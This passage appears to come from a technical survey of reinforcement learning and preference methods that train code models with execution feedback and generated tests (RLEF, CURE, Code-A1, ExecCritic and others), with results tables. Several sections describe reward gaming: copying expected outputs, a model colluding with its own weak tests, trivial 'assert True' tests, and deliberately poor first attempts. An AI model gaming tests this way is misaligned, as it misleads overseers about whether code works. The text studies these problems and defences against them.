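Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested DPO and KTO again in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* and got smaller gains. One of their models, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct, seems to be the one used in the PLUM study and had the same starting score of 71.3% on HumanEval+. KTO raised that score to 72.6%, compared with 76.8% in the PLUM study. This was not a replication, because they trained on different problems and kept at most one passing and one failing program per problem, but it suggests that PLUM's gains depend on the tasks and the setup.

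Their own method, Step-KTOder, is meant to avoid penalising the correct parts of a failed program. A larger model splits a known solution into functions and writes tests for each one. The model being trained then fills in the function bodies, and each function is tested separately, as well as the whole program. The loss is KTO's loss for the program plus a similar term for each tested function.

The function verdicts usually identify the faulty code. When the researchers replaced the failed functions with the reference versions, 74.9% of the failed programs passed. Replacing the same number of functions that had passed repaired only 1.2%. Some function tests also exposed bugs in programs that had passed all the original tests. In a task-scheduling problem, for example, one program left the total number of tasks out of a calculation, so it could return too small an answer.

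Better localisation led to only slightly better models. With Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, Step-KTOder matched KTO's 83.5% on HumanEval+ and raised the score on the hard part of BigCodeBench from 11.5% to 12.8%, a gain of two problems out of 148. It still beat KTO there when Nechnech and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, so the advantage is probably real. *SkelDPO* (2026) also concentrates preference learning on parts of a program, specifically those that most affect its speed.

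Nechnech and colleagues also tried replacing execution with GPT-5.4 mini, which read each function and its tests and predicted the result. It correctly rejected 94.1% of the functions that failed but accepted only 52.2% of those that passed. Training on its predictions gave a score on the hard BigCodeBench problems about a quarter lower than training on execution results, and also lower than ordinary KTO.

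## RLEF: reinforcement learning with error messages in the conversation

PLUM and DSTC run programs only to decide which examples the model should prefer. The model never receives the test results, which often contain more information than a pass or fail. If the wrong program from the running example fails on `[3, 3, 1]`, the message `expected 1, got 3` suggests that the program doesn't handle duplicates correctly. Llama 3's data pipeline already used such messages when the model revised its answers, but the training was ordinary fine-tuning on the dialogues whose final program passed the tests.

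*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), also from Meta, used reinforcement learning to teach Llama models to revise their programs. The programming contest problems came from CodeContests, which PLUM had also used. People wrote the problems and the original tests, and the collection also includes generated tests. The model being trained writes only the attempts, so a program and its tests are less likely to share a mistake than in SelfCodeAlign. In later systems, the model also writes tests during reinforcement learning.

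### Three attempts at one problem

Each problem has public tests, which appear in the problem statement, and private tests, which contestants don't see. A training episode works as follows.

1. The model receives the problem and writes a Python program.
2. A computer runs the program on the public tests.
3. If a test fails, the failing input and the expected and actual outputs go into the conversation. If the program crashed or ran out of time or memory, the feedback says so. The model then writes a new program, with its earlier attempts and their results still in the prompt.
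4. Once a program passes the public tests, or after the third attempt, the computer also runs the private tests on the last program. The result determines the reward.

The private tests stay out of the conversation, so the model can't hack the reward simply by copying expected outputs from the feedback into its next program. Running only the public tests between attempts also saves time. The median problem in the evaluation sets has only one public test.

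In one published conversation, the task was to find the largest remainder from dividing $a$ by $b$, where $l \le b \le a \le r$. The model's first program returned 13 for $l = 8$ and $r = 26$, and the feedback showed that the answer should be 12. The second program tried every possible $b$, which gives the right answer but takes too long when $r$ is close to a billion. After the feedback reported this, the model went back to its first approach and corrected the formula. The third program is equivalent to this:

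```python
def largest_remainder(l, r):
    b = max(l, r // 2 + 1)
    return r % b
```

For 8 and 26, `b` is 14 and the remainder is 12. This program passed the public and private tests.

### PPO and the reward

GRPO compares a program with others for the same task. RLEF uses an older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which instead trains a second network to predict the reward. If $c_t$ is the conversation before response $a_t$, this value network predicts $V(c_t)$, the total reward still to come. The response's advantage is the reward that actually follows minus this prediction:

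$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T}\left(r_i - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i \mid c_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid c_i)}\right) - V(c_t)$$

The reward $r_i$ is +1 if the last program passes all public and private tests and −1 if it fails any of them. A response without valid code gets −0.2. Gehring and colleagues added this penalty after early experiments in which the model sometimes wrote invalid code before its last attempt. All other responses get 0. The $\beta$ term, with $\beta$ set to 0.05, penalises drifting from the original model, and PPO clips large updates in the same way as GRPO.

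Suppose the value network predicts −0.2 before the first attempt and 0.3 before the second. The first program fails a public test and the second passes all the tests. If we ignore the drift penalty, the first response gets an advantage of 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 and the second gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Training makes both responses more likely, even though the first program was wrong, because the method rewards the whole conversation regardless of whether the first attempt contributed to the success.

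PPO takes a lot of compute because it also trains the value network. A training run for the 70-billion-parameter model took about 20 hours on 2,304 H100 GPUs.

### Results by model size

Gehring and colleagues trained on about 12,700 problems and tested on 165 others. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when the model can write up to three programs for each. In the "separate" column, the model writes them independently. In the other columns, it sees feedback after each failed attempt.

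| Model | CodeContests, separate | CodeContests, feedback | HumanEval+, feedback | MBPP+, feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 | 10.5 | 63.9 | 60.5 |
| + RLEF | 9.7 | 16.0 | 69.5 | 63.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 | 27.4 | 75.0 | 70.2 |
| + RLEF | 30.3 | 40.1 | 80.4 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o | 25.3 | 24.3 | 80.7 | 71.7 |

Before training, the Llama models gained little or nothing from feedback. The same was true of GPT-4o, which solved slightly more CodeContests problems with three independent attempts than with feedback. After RLEF, feedback added 6.3 points for the 8B model and 9.8 for the 70B. The paper also gives the 70B model's score as 38.0 in places. AlphaCodium, an earlier system built on GPT-4, solved 29% of the test problems by generating 100 programs per problem, of which it could submit five.

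The older Llama 3.0 8B rose from 3.2% to 12.1%. Gains were smaller when the models could generate more programs per problem. With 100 programs per problem and ten submissions, the 70B model improved from 50.3% to 54.5%. Gehring and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the model's answers less varied, which matters more when it has many attempts.

Some of the improvement carried over to short functions. With feedback, both models gained more than five points on HumanEval+ and two to three on MBPP+. This is better transfer than simple self-distillation achieved from contest problems, but the test conditions differ, because here the models saw results from the benchmarks' original tests before their final programs were scored on the larger test sets. When the models wrote three separate programs without feedback, the 8B model gained 2.2 points on HumanEval+ and lost 1.3 on MBPP+.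 So part of what transferred was skill at using feedback, which helps users only if tests are available.

More recent models may need less special training to use test feedback. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) includes a small experiment with Aider, a coding assistant that can use various models. One round of test feedback and rewriting helped every model and brought most above 90% on single-request tasks that required correct and secure code. But the feedback came from the benchmark's own tests, and the experiment didn't compare rewriting after feedback with making a second, independent attempt.

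### Fine-tuning on successful conversations

A simpler way to teach a model to revise its code is to collect conversations that ended in success and train the model to imitate them. Gehring and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B attempt every training problem 100 times, which produced 313,639 successful conversations. They then fine-tuned both the 70B and 8B models on the final programs, with the preceding conversation as context. This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning for the 70B model and distillation for the 8B.

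| Training | 8B | 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.5 | 27.5 |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations | 10.0 | 27.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, single attempts | 10.9 | 32.9 |
| RLEF | 16.0 | 40.1 |

Fine-tuning didn't improve results on the test problems, although it helped a little on a separate validation set. Reinforcement learning also uses failures and fresh samples, but the comparison doesn't show which of the two caused the difference in results.

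The third row comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote one program per episode and saw no feedback. When tested with feedback, the 70B model improved by 5.4 points, a little under half of RLEF's gain. The 8B model hardly improved, so it needed to practise revision during training.

### Does the model use the feedback?

A model could do better on its second attempt without using the error message, for example if it had simply learned to try something different. To test this, Gehring and colleagues replaced the feedback with messages from running a faulty program for an unrelated problem. The conversation still ended when the model's own program passed the public tests, so a new request meant that the last attempt had failed.

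With unrelated feedback, the RLEF models repaired far fewer errors. Their pass@1 was lower than with accurate feedback, and the gap widened as they got more attempts, so the content of the feedback affects what they write. But their pass@10, counted over ten conversations, dropped only slightly. Much of their ability to find a correct program therefore comes from trying varied solutions, and accurate feedback makes them find one more reliably.

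The untrained models often repeated the same program even after the feedback showed an error, while the RLEF models made larger changes.

False feedback can also mislead a model, so the experiment may overstate how much the true messages help. The researchers avoided this problem in another experiment by training an 8B model to make three attempts without any feedback. It scored 10.9% on the test problems, compared with 16.0% with feedback. This comparison is also imperfect, because the model without feedback had to keep rewriting its program even after it passed the public tests and could replace a good program with a bad one. Still, the two experiments together are good evidence that the model trained with feedback learned to use the messages.

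### All tests or a share of them

RLEF gives the same reward of −1 to a program that fails one test and a program that fails all of them. On hard problems, every program in a group may fail, and the group then gives GRPO no training signal. An obvious remedy is to reward the share of tests passed.

Li, Liu and colleagues compared the two rewards in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026). They trained on 3,521 problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCode, sampling 16 programs per problem, and tested on 403 other problems. They used both GRPO and RLOO, a similar method that compares each program's reward with the average for the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

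| Model and method | Pass@1, all or nothing | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, all or nothing | Pass@16, pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

The pass-rate reward sped up early training in the first experiment, but the advantage disappeared. Final pass@1 was about the same as with the all-or-nothing reward for three of the four pairs and lower for Qwen3-4B. Pass@16 was lower every time, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. Starting with the pass-rate reward and switching to the other after a third of the training didn't help either.

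The problem, Li and colleagues argue, is that a higher pass rate often doesn't mean a program is closer to a correct one. A lack of information was not the cause, because among groups with any difference in reward, more than three quarters had at least three different pass rates.

In the remainder problem, for example, the model's first program needed a small correction, and its second needed a faster algorithm. If eight of ten tests used small numbers, the slow second program would pass those eight. The first program is wrong whenever $r$ is even and $l$ is at most half of $r$, so it might pass only five. In a group with just these two programs, a pass-rate reward would push the model towards the slow algorithm and away from the nearly correct formula.

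Li and colleagues took 392 tasks on which all 16 programs had failed at least one test. For each task, they made one small training update and measured whether a known correct solution became more likely. On average, its likelihood barely changed, because some of the programs made the solution more likely and others made it less likely, so their effects largely cancelled out.

DeepSeek-R1 then compared each failed program with the correct solution and described what was wrong. In 57% of the tasks, training rewarded a program with an unsuitable approach while penalising one that needed only a small fix. These labels depend on one model's judgement and on the chosen solution. A program that uses a different algorithm might be close to correct without resembling that solution. Even so, the explanation fits the results well.

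Partial credit can still help if it is designed differently. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, point out that most tests in a typical set are easy. For 53% of the problems in one training collection, more than nine tenths of the tests were ones that over 80% of the model's programs passed. A program can therefore earn a high pass rate without solving the difficult part. Their method, VeRPO, gives each test the weight

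$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha\rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j) + \delta}$$

where $\rho_j$ is the share of programs that pass test $j$, and $\hat N(\rho_j)$ estimates how many tests have a similar pass rate. The constant $\alpha$ controls how much more the harder tests count, and $\delta$ prevents division by very small numbers. A large group of easy tests thus counts for little. The method adds this partial credit to an all-or-nothing reward.

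With Qwen3-8B and up to four attempts per problem, VeRPO solved 40.4% of a set of problems from the contest site Codeforces, compared with 31.6% for all-or-nothing GRPO and 29.4% for the plain pass rate. A version of VeRPO without partial credit reached 34.7%, so about a third of the gain over GRPO came from other changes. With one attempt per problem, VeRPO beat GRPO by an average of only 1.3 points across six benchmarks. This may be why Li and colleagues, who tested single attempts, found no benefit from giving difficult tests more weight.

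### Finding the part that was wrong

Even a well-designed reward for whole programs penalises the correct parts of a failed program along with the mistake. Step-KTOder narrowed the penalty to single functions. Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, narrowed it further by looking for the first step at which a program goes wrong.

Their method runs a failed program and a known correct one on the same input and records the variables' values. A second language model compares the two records and finds where they first differ. Only the tokens for that step then receive the advantage. In one example, a function for finding the longest strictly increasing subsequence used `>=` where it needed `>`. On `[1, 3, 3, 5]` it returned 4 instead of 3. The two programs first differed when they compared the two 3s, so the penalty went to the comparison.

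This only works for failed programs that run and have roughly the same structure as the correct solution, which made up about 35% of the samples. For programs with syntax or runtime errors, the method uses the location in the error message. It treats all other programs much as GRPO does.

| Where the advantage goes | HumanEval | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole program (GRPO) | 79.0 | 67.4 |
| A random step | 79.6 | 67.1 |
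| The last difference | 80.2 | 67.5 |
| The first difference | 82.1 | 68.9 |

The first difference worked best, as one would expect if it usually causes the failure. The gain over GRPO on HumanEval is about five problems. It disappeared when the second model had 1.5 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, with scores of 78.9% and 66.1%, no better than GRPO. Kumar and colleagues stress that the trained model was still much better at programming than this smaller model, which makes distillation an unlikely explanation. The method also needs correct solutions, which a model that invents its own tasks doesn't have.

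Another way to find the mistake is to let the model look at its program again after seeing the feedback. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version SDPO. The same model calculates the probability of each token in its original program twice, with and without the feedback $f$ in the prompt:

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, f, o_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}$$

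If the feedback shows that `[3, 3, 1]` should give 1, the model will probably assign a lower probability to `xs` after `sorted(` and a higher one to `set`. Training moves the predictions it makes without feedback towards those it makes with feedback. The prompt can also include a successful program from the same group.

Qwen3-8B started at 27.9% on LiveCodeBench v6 and reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. In a shorter experiment, the model scored 42.6% with only a successful program in the prompt and 48.3% when the test output was added. However, the researchers trained and evaluated on the same 131 problems, holding back only half of the tests, so the results don't show how well the improvement would carry over to new problems.

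### A case where feedback added nothing

In *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, Barnes (2026) adapted SDPO to GPU kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors, and got the opposite result. The goal was to write kernels that were correct and faster than a reference version. With execution feedback in the prompt, 26.3% of the model's kernels met both criteria, compared with 30.4% without it. The version without feedback did better in all three runs.

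This is weak evidence against feedback in general. The experiment covered five tasks and one model, GPT-OSS-120B, and the scores varied by up to 17 points between runs. It also used only a few updates on the tasks being tested, not a full training run. In the first run, the model scored 37.5% before the updates, 35.6% after updates with feedback, and 38.8% after updates without it, so neither version changed the score much.

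Barnes suggests that feedback is redundant when a measured speed already provides a detailed reward, or that such a large model has already learned the information in the error messages. The first explanation is not entirely convincing, because SDPO replaces the numerical reward in both versions. Another possibility is that there were few errors to explain. After its earlier training, the model's kernels were correct 98.4% of the time but on average slower than the reference. An error message can point to a wrong value, but a running time doesn't show how to make a program faster.

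### Execution rewards in larger training projects

Developers of open models have used both kinds of reward. Xiaomi's 2025 model MiMo groups tests by difficulty and gives partial credit, according to Li and colleagues. They note that the MiMo report includes only a brief evaluation of this method, and their own version did no better than an all-or-nothing reward. DeepSWE, also from 2025, was trained to repair whole software projects using a reward based on test results, according to Masud and colleagues. Running a project's tests is much slower than checking a short function, so other developers have used faster substitutes, such as similarity to a known fix.

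When a model can make several attempts, developers also have to decide how much to reward the early ones. *MURPHY* (2025) extends GRPO to conversations with feedback and gives a failed program the best score among the revisions that follow from it. This rewards failures that lead to a solution, without requiring PPO's value network. With three attempts, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on 1,000 problems scored about six points higher on HumanEval and MBPP than one trained with the best competing method.

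*MusaCoder* (2026), a report on a model that writes kernels for Moore Threads graphics processors, warns that if only the final or best attempt counts, the model may learn to write a poor first program and rely on feedback to fix it. RLEF's smaller model illustrates this risk, since after training it solved more contest problems with feedback but fewer when it had to write each program independently. Extra attempts also take time to compile and test, so MusaCoder's developers base the reward mainly on the first attempt and use later ones as additional information.

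## CURE and Code-A1: learning to write code and tests together

RLEF used contest problems that came with tests. Most programming tasks have no tests, and the rest often have only a few. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out that even carefully curated benchmarks typically have only three to five tests per problem. A fixed set of tests also doesn't get harder as the model improves, so a program that handles only the common inputs can keep earning full reward.

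The model could write the missing tests itself, but models are often worse at this than at programming. In *Learning to Solve and Verify*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B do both for problems from MBPP. It solved 38.6% of the problems, but the reference solution passed only 18.6% of the model's test sets. Reasoning step by step and taking a majority vote on each expected output raised the second figure to 31.4%. But when the researchers used these tests to choose among several programs per problem, the share of problems solved fell to 35.0%.

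Weak tests can also do harm during training, as Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *ZeroCoder*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on tests it had written. Its average score on programming benchmarks fell from 34.7% to 31.1% with tests written in advance, and to 32.9% with new tests written during training. In both cases, only the programs were rewarded, so the model was not trained to write better tests. CURE and Code-A1 also reward good tests.

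### CURE: a reward for useful tests

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CURE, which trains one model to write both programs and tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and, from the problem description alone, 16 tests. CURE then runs every program on all 16 tests and on the problem's labelled tests, which have correct expected outputs. A program's reward is the number of labelled tests it passes, and a program that passes them all counts as correct.

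A useful test has the right expected output and makes wrong programs fail. To combine these aims in one reward, the researchers consider a correct program and a wrong one, and rank higher whichever passes more of the model's tests. Let $p_u$ be the chance that a test is correct, $p_{01}$ the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and $p_{00}$ the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test.

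- On a correct test, the correct program always passes. It gains a lead of one if the wrong program fails, which has probability $1-p_{01}$.
- On a wrong test, the correct program always fails. It falls behind by one if the wrong program passes, which has probability $p_{00}$.

The correct program's average lead per test is therefore

$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}$$

If $\mu$ is positive, the correct program becomes almost certain to win as the number of tests grows. If $\mu$ is negative, adding tests makes the wrong program more likely to win.

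CURE estimates $\mu$ for each test from the results of the 16 programs. Leaving out a constant factor, this gives test $u$ the reward

$$R(u) = \begin{cases} \text{number of wrong programs that fail } u & \text{if all correct programs pass } u\\ -\,\text{number of wrong programs that pass } u & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With the three programs from the DSTC example, the test that expects 2 for `[1, 2, 3]` earns 1, because the right program passes and one of the two wrong ones fails. The test that expects 1 for `[3, 3, 1]` earns 2, because the right program passes and both wrong ones fail. The faulty test that expects 5 for `[4, 5]` earns −1, because the right program fails and the program that returns the largest number passes. A trivial test that all three programs pass earns 0.

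A simpler reward would give 1 to any test that all correct programs pass, even a trivial one. After the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model with this reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests and 14.7% of the wrong ones, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under CURE's reward. If 70% of the tests were correct in both cases, $\mu$ would be 0.36 with the simpler reward and 0.42 with CURE's.

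The derivation assumes that the tests are independent of each other, which is doubtful when one model writes them all. If the model misreads a problem, its wrong programs may pass many of its wrong tests, and $\mu$ can become negative for that problem. During training, the labelled tests guard against this because they determine which programs count as correct. The model has no labelled tests when it later chooses among its own programs for a new problem.

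CURE works without ground-truth code, but it does use labelled tests. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) notes that these tests are still a form of reference supervision.

### Better tests, slightly better programs

CURE trained three models from Alibaba on 4,500 CodeContests problems. The table shows averages over five benchmarks. For the last column, each model writes 16 programs and 16 tests per problem and submits the program that passes the most tests.

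| Model | Correct tests | Correct programs, one try | Correct programs, best of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.3 → 60.0 | 30.2 → 34.5 | 36.5 → 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 40.2 → 82.9 | 35.8 → 42.1 | 45.2 → 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.4 → 78.5 | 63.4 → 64.9 | 69.0 → 70.8 |

For the two Qwen2.5 models, test accuracy rose by an average of 37.8 percentage points. Single-try programming accuracy rose by 5.3 points and best-of-16 accuracy by 9.0. A model can raise its test accuracy by choosing inputs with easy answers, which CURE's prompt encourages, so the best-of-16 result is better evidence that the tests became more useful.

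Qwen3-4B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, improved much less at programming. For this model, CURE also penalised long answers, which cut the average length of its test-writing responses by about a third.

The researchers then used the trained 4B model's tests in place of labelled tests as the reward for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. After 150 training steps, the 14B model had improved about as much at programming and writing tests as it did with labelled tests. This is promising for developers who have problems without tests. But the 4B model had itself been trained with labelled tests, and it was much more accurate at programming than the 14B model, averaging 65% on a single try compared with 36%. The experiment therefore resembles distillation more than self-improvement.

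### Collusion between programs and tests

CURE's test writer never sees the programs, so its tests can miss mistakes specific to one of them. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) give an example in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*. The task is to find how far each lantern's light must reach to cover a whole street. Many of CURE's programs checked the gaps between lanterns and the far end of the street, but not the beginning. On a street of length 10 with lanterns at 8 and 9, such a program returns 1 instead of 8. A test writer that reads the code could notice the missing check and put all the lanterns near the far end, while one that sees only the problem would choose such an input only by luck.

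However, showing the program to the test writer creates a problem if one model plays both roles. In the running example, the model could write the program that mishandles duplicates, detect the bug, and test only on `[1, 2, 3]`. The program would pass, and the reward for passing can offset any reward lost for writing a weak test. The Code-A1 paper calls this self-collusion. It doesn't require intent, because training reinforces any combination of programs and tests that earns a high total reward.

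Hiding the program is one defence, but a stricter reward for tests can also work. Tang and colleagues' FixAudit trains one model to repair programs and to write tests for them, in separate stages. The model sees the program it is testing, but a test earns a reward only if its expected output matches that of a reference solution and it exposes a bug in a program, so trivial tests earn nothing.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, FixAudit solved an average of 34.7% of the problems in four contest benchmarks. When the test writer wasn't given the program, the average fell to 30.0%. Tang and colleagues also retrained CURE from the same base model on the same problems, and it solved 23.1%. FixAudit repairs its programs while CURE only chooses among them, so the comparison with CURE doesn't isolate the effect of better tests.

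### Code-A1: two models with opposed rewards

Code-A1 trains two separate copies of a model, one to write programs and the other to write tests that those programs fail. The test model can safely read the programs because it isn't rewarded when they pass. For each problem, a training step works as follows.

1. The code model writes eight programs.
2. For each program, the test model reads the problem and the program and writes eight sets of five tests.
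3. A computer runs the test inputs on a reference solution and discards duplicates and inputs that cause an error. If a test has the wrong expected output, the computer replaces it with the reference solution's output but still counts the test as invalid.
4. The computer runs each program on its new tests and on old tests for the same problem that earlier programs failed.

The store of old tests is called the Mistake Book. Each test has a counter that goes up when a program fails the test and down when a program passes. A test is removed when its counter reaches zero. The store keeps the code model from forgetting how to avoid earlier mistakes while it learns to handle new tests.

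Let $P_{\text{old}}$ and $P_{\text{new}}$ be the shares of old and new tests that a program passes, and $V$ the share of new tests that are valid. The rewards are

$$R_{\text{code}} = \frac{P_{\text{old}} + P_{\text{new}}}{2}$$

$$R_{\text{test}} = \alpha V + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}} + 1}{2}$$

The weight $\alpha$ balances validity against difficulty, and the researchers set it to 0.5. If a problem has no old tests yet, the code model's reward is just $P_{\text{new}}$, and $1-P_{\text{new}}$ replaces the fraction in the test model's reward.

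Suppose a program passes 60% of the old tests and 20% of the new ones, and 80% of the new tests are valid. The code model's reward is (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.4. The new tests' difficulty score is (0.6 − 0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.7, so the test model's reward is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75. If the test model had instead written trivial tests that were all valid, and the program had passed them all, the code model's reward would be 0.8 and the test model's 0.65. Both models train with GRPO, so even this modest difference pushes the test model towards harder tests.

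In one published example, the task is to find all distinct sets of three numbers in a list that add up to a target. The code model's program could return the same set twice, but it passed all eight tests that came with the problem, as well as the tests that the test model wrote before training. After training, the test model wrote tests using lists with many repeated numbers, such as `[-2, 1, 1, 1, 1]` with a target of 0, which exposed the bug.

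### How much did the second model help?

Wang and colleagues trained Code-A1 on 9,688 hard problems from the KodCode collection. They compared it with GRPO training on the labelled tests and with a one-model version that hides the programs from the test writer. They call this second version self-play, although the model doesn't invent its own problems. The table shows average single-try scores on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench.

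| Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct | Before training | Labelled tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 51.2 | 56.2 | 55.9 | 57.0 |
| 3B | 60.8 | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.2 |
| 7B | 68.4 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 70.7 |

Code-A1 had the highest average at every size, but simpler methods achieved most of the same improvement. Code-A1 beat labelled tests by 0.7 points at 1.5B, 1.0 at 3B and only about 0.3 at 7B. The Code-A1 paper calls these tests human-annotated, but they appear to come from KodCode, which its own paper describes as synthetic. The result is therefore weak evidence that Code-A1 can match tests written by people.

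The researchers also scored the test models by multiplying the accuracy of their tests by the share of planted bugs that the tests caught. Training raised the 3B test model's score from 8.9% to 15.3%, slightly above the untrained 7B model's 14.7%. But the self-play version reached 15.1%, so a single model that never saw the programs learned to write tests almost as well. Even after training, only 37% of the 7B test model's tests were accurate, so the method relies heavily on the reference solution to correct them.

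For the 1.5B models, the researchers removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Version | Programming average | Test score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full Code-A1 | 57.0 | 7.1 |
| Test model doesn't see the program | 55.0 | 5.6 |
| No Mistake Book | 55.8 | 7.0 |
| Test model doesn't predict outputs | 56.6 | 2.4 |

Hiding the program from the test writer hurt the code model most. It also put Code-A1 below the self-play version, which hides the program too but uses one model. The benefit therefore seems to come from letting the test writer read the code, not from simply having two models.

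When the test model wrote only inputs and the reference solution supplied all the outputs, the test model's ability to write complete tests collapsed, but the code model's score fell by only 0.4 points. So the test model helps the code model mainly by finding inputs that expose mistakes.

The balance between validity and difficulty also mattered. The test score fell to 3.9% when validity was not rewarded, and the test model settled on trivial tests when difficulty was not rewarded.

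In another experiment, the researchers had the finished 1.5B test model write a fixed set of tests, then trained a new code model on them with ordinary GRPO. The new model reached 56.8%, almost as good as the full method. If the tests are good, the code model seems to gain little from training against a test model that improves alongside it.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Code-A1 can't be used without a reference solution. That solution comes from outside the system, so Code-A1 is not wholly self-supervised. A reference solution is arguably more valuable than CURE's labelled tests, because running it on any valid input produces another correct test. UTRL, another adversarial method for training test writers, also depends on reference programs, according to *LLM-Based Test Generation*.

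### Learning without reference answers

Opposed rewards discourage collusion, but they don't correct a misunderstanding that both models share. Code-A1's two models start as copies of each other, so they may well misread the same problems. The reference solution catches such errors during training.

In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) examined what happens without such a check. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base to read "at most n" as "less than n". The model then wrote tasks and programs, predicted what the programs should return, and trained on the predictions that matched an answer key. When the key came from running the model's own programs, it repeated the misreading on all 431 relevant tasks they could check in the first round. After three rounds, at most 3% of the model's answers to separate test questions were right.

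When the key came from programs written by the original model, which didn't have the misreading, 23% to 58% of the answers were right. These figures are a best case, because the researchers had planted the error and knew which model was free of it.

In Sol-Ver, by Lin and colleagues, the programs and tests can share a misreading of the problem. It was an early attempt to train a model to write both, using supervised fine-tuning and DPO instead of reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 8B wrote about 103,000 problems from snippets of open-source code, then several programs for each. For the tests, it wrote inputs first and chose each expected output by majority vote. When a program passed all the tests, Sol-Ver treated both as correct.

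The model first trained on these matching programs and tests. In the DPO stage, the rejected programs had failed the accepted tests, and the rejected tests used outputs that had lost the vote. The researchers repeated the whole process twice with the improved model.

| Accuracy | Before training | After round 1 | After round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP, programs | 38.6 | 40.8 | 41.0 |
| MBPP, test outputs | 42.7 | 49.5 | 51.8 |
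| LiveCodeBench, programs | 18.2 | 26.0 | 27.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, test outputs | 20.1 | 37.1 | 41.5 |

Most of the gains came in the first round, and some of them may have come from learning the answer format, as with SelfCodeAlign's base model. Later rounds still corrected some mistakes. For a task that converts seconds to whole minutes, the test's expected output for 3,781 seconds was 3 in the first round, 61 in the second, and 63, the correct answer, in the third.

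Only 45% of the problems in the first round had a program that passed all the tests. To use more of the data, the researchers also tried accepting programs that passed only some tests. With no minimum pass rate, this doubled the number of DPO pairs but lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 26.0% to 22.4%.

ZeroCoder uses reinforcement learning instead, also without known answers. It runs a model's programs and tests against each other and rewards the programs that a selection rule picks as probably correct. One rule groups programs that pass the same tests and favours groups with strong agreement. ZeroCoder also rewards a test if one of the selected programs passes it. This alone would reward even a useless test such as `assert True`, so ZeroCoder makes small changes to the program and gives extra reward for each faulty version that fails the test.

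Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct improved from 34.7% to between 35.1% and 39.8%, depending on the selection rule. A rule can become less reliable as the model changes during training, so Fan and colleagues also tried adjusting the rule with ten labelled problems, which supplied some correct rewards as well. This raised the score to 42.2%. Without the extra reward for catching faulty versions, the score was 35.3%.

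### ExecCritic: tests for whole repositories

All these systems test short programs. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to real software projects. A test agent reads a bug report and the buggy code, but no attempted fix, and writes a regression test that should fail now and pass once the bug is fixed. A repair agent then tries to fix the bug. It can revise its work up to five times after seeing the test's output, but it can't change the test. The two agents are separately trained versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

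A test must fail on the buggy code before the repair agent can use it. This check is weak because a test that no program could pass would also satisfy it. The training reward is stricter, and is zero unless the test fails on the buggy code and passes on the reference fix. If it does both, the researchers run it on up to eight other attempted fixes already known to be right or wrong. They average the share of right fixes that pass and the share of wrong fixes that fail. The reward is 1 if this average is 100%, 0.5 if it is at least 80% but below 100%, and 0.2 otherwise.

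For example, a test that accepts three of four correct fixes and rejects all four incorrect ones has an average accuracy of 87.5% and receives a reward of 0.5. The reward is halved if the agent took many more steps than in its quickest attempt with the same score.

Before training, 22.2% of the agent's tests on SWE-bench Verified failed on the buggy code and passed on the reference fix. Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples from a stronger model raised this to 39.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 62.2%. The next table shows how the tests affected repairs.

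| Source of the tests | Original repair agent | Trained repair agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tests | 61.2 | 68.3 |
| Original test agent | 57.3 | 64.6 |
| Trained test agent | 64.1 | 72.6 |
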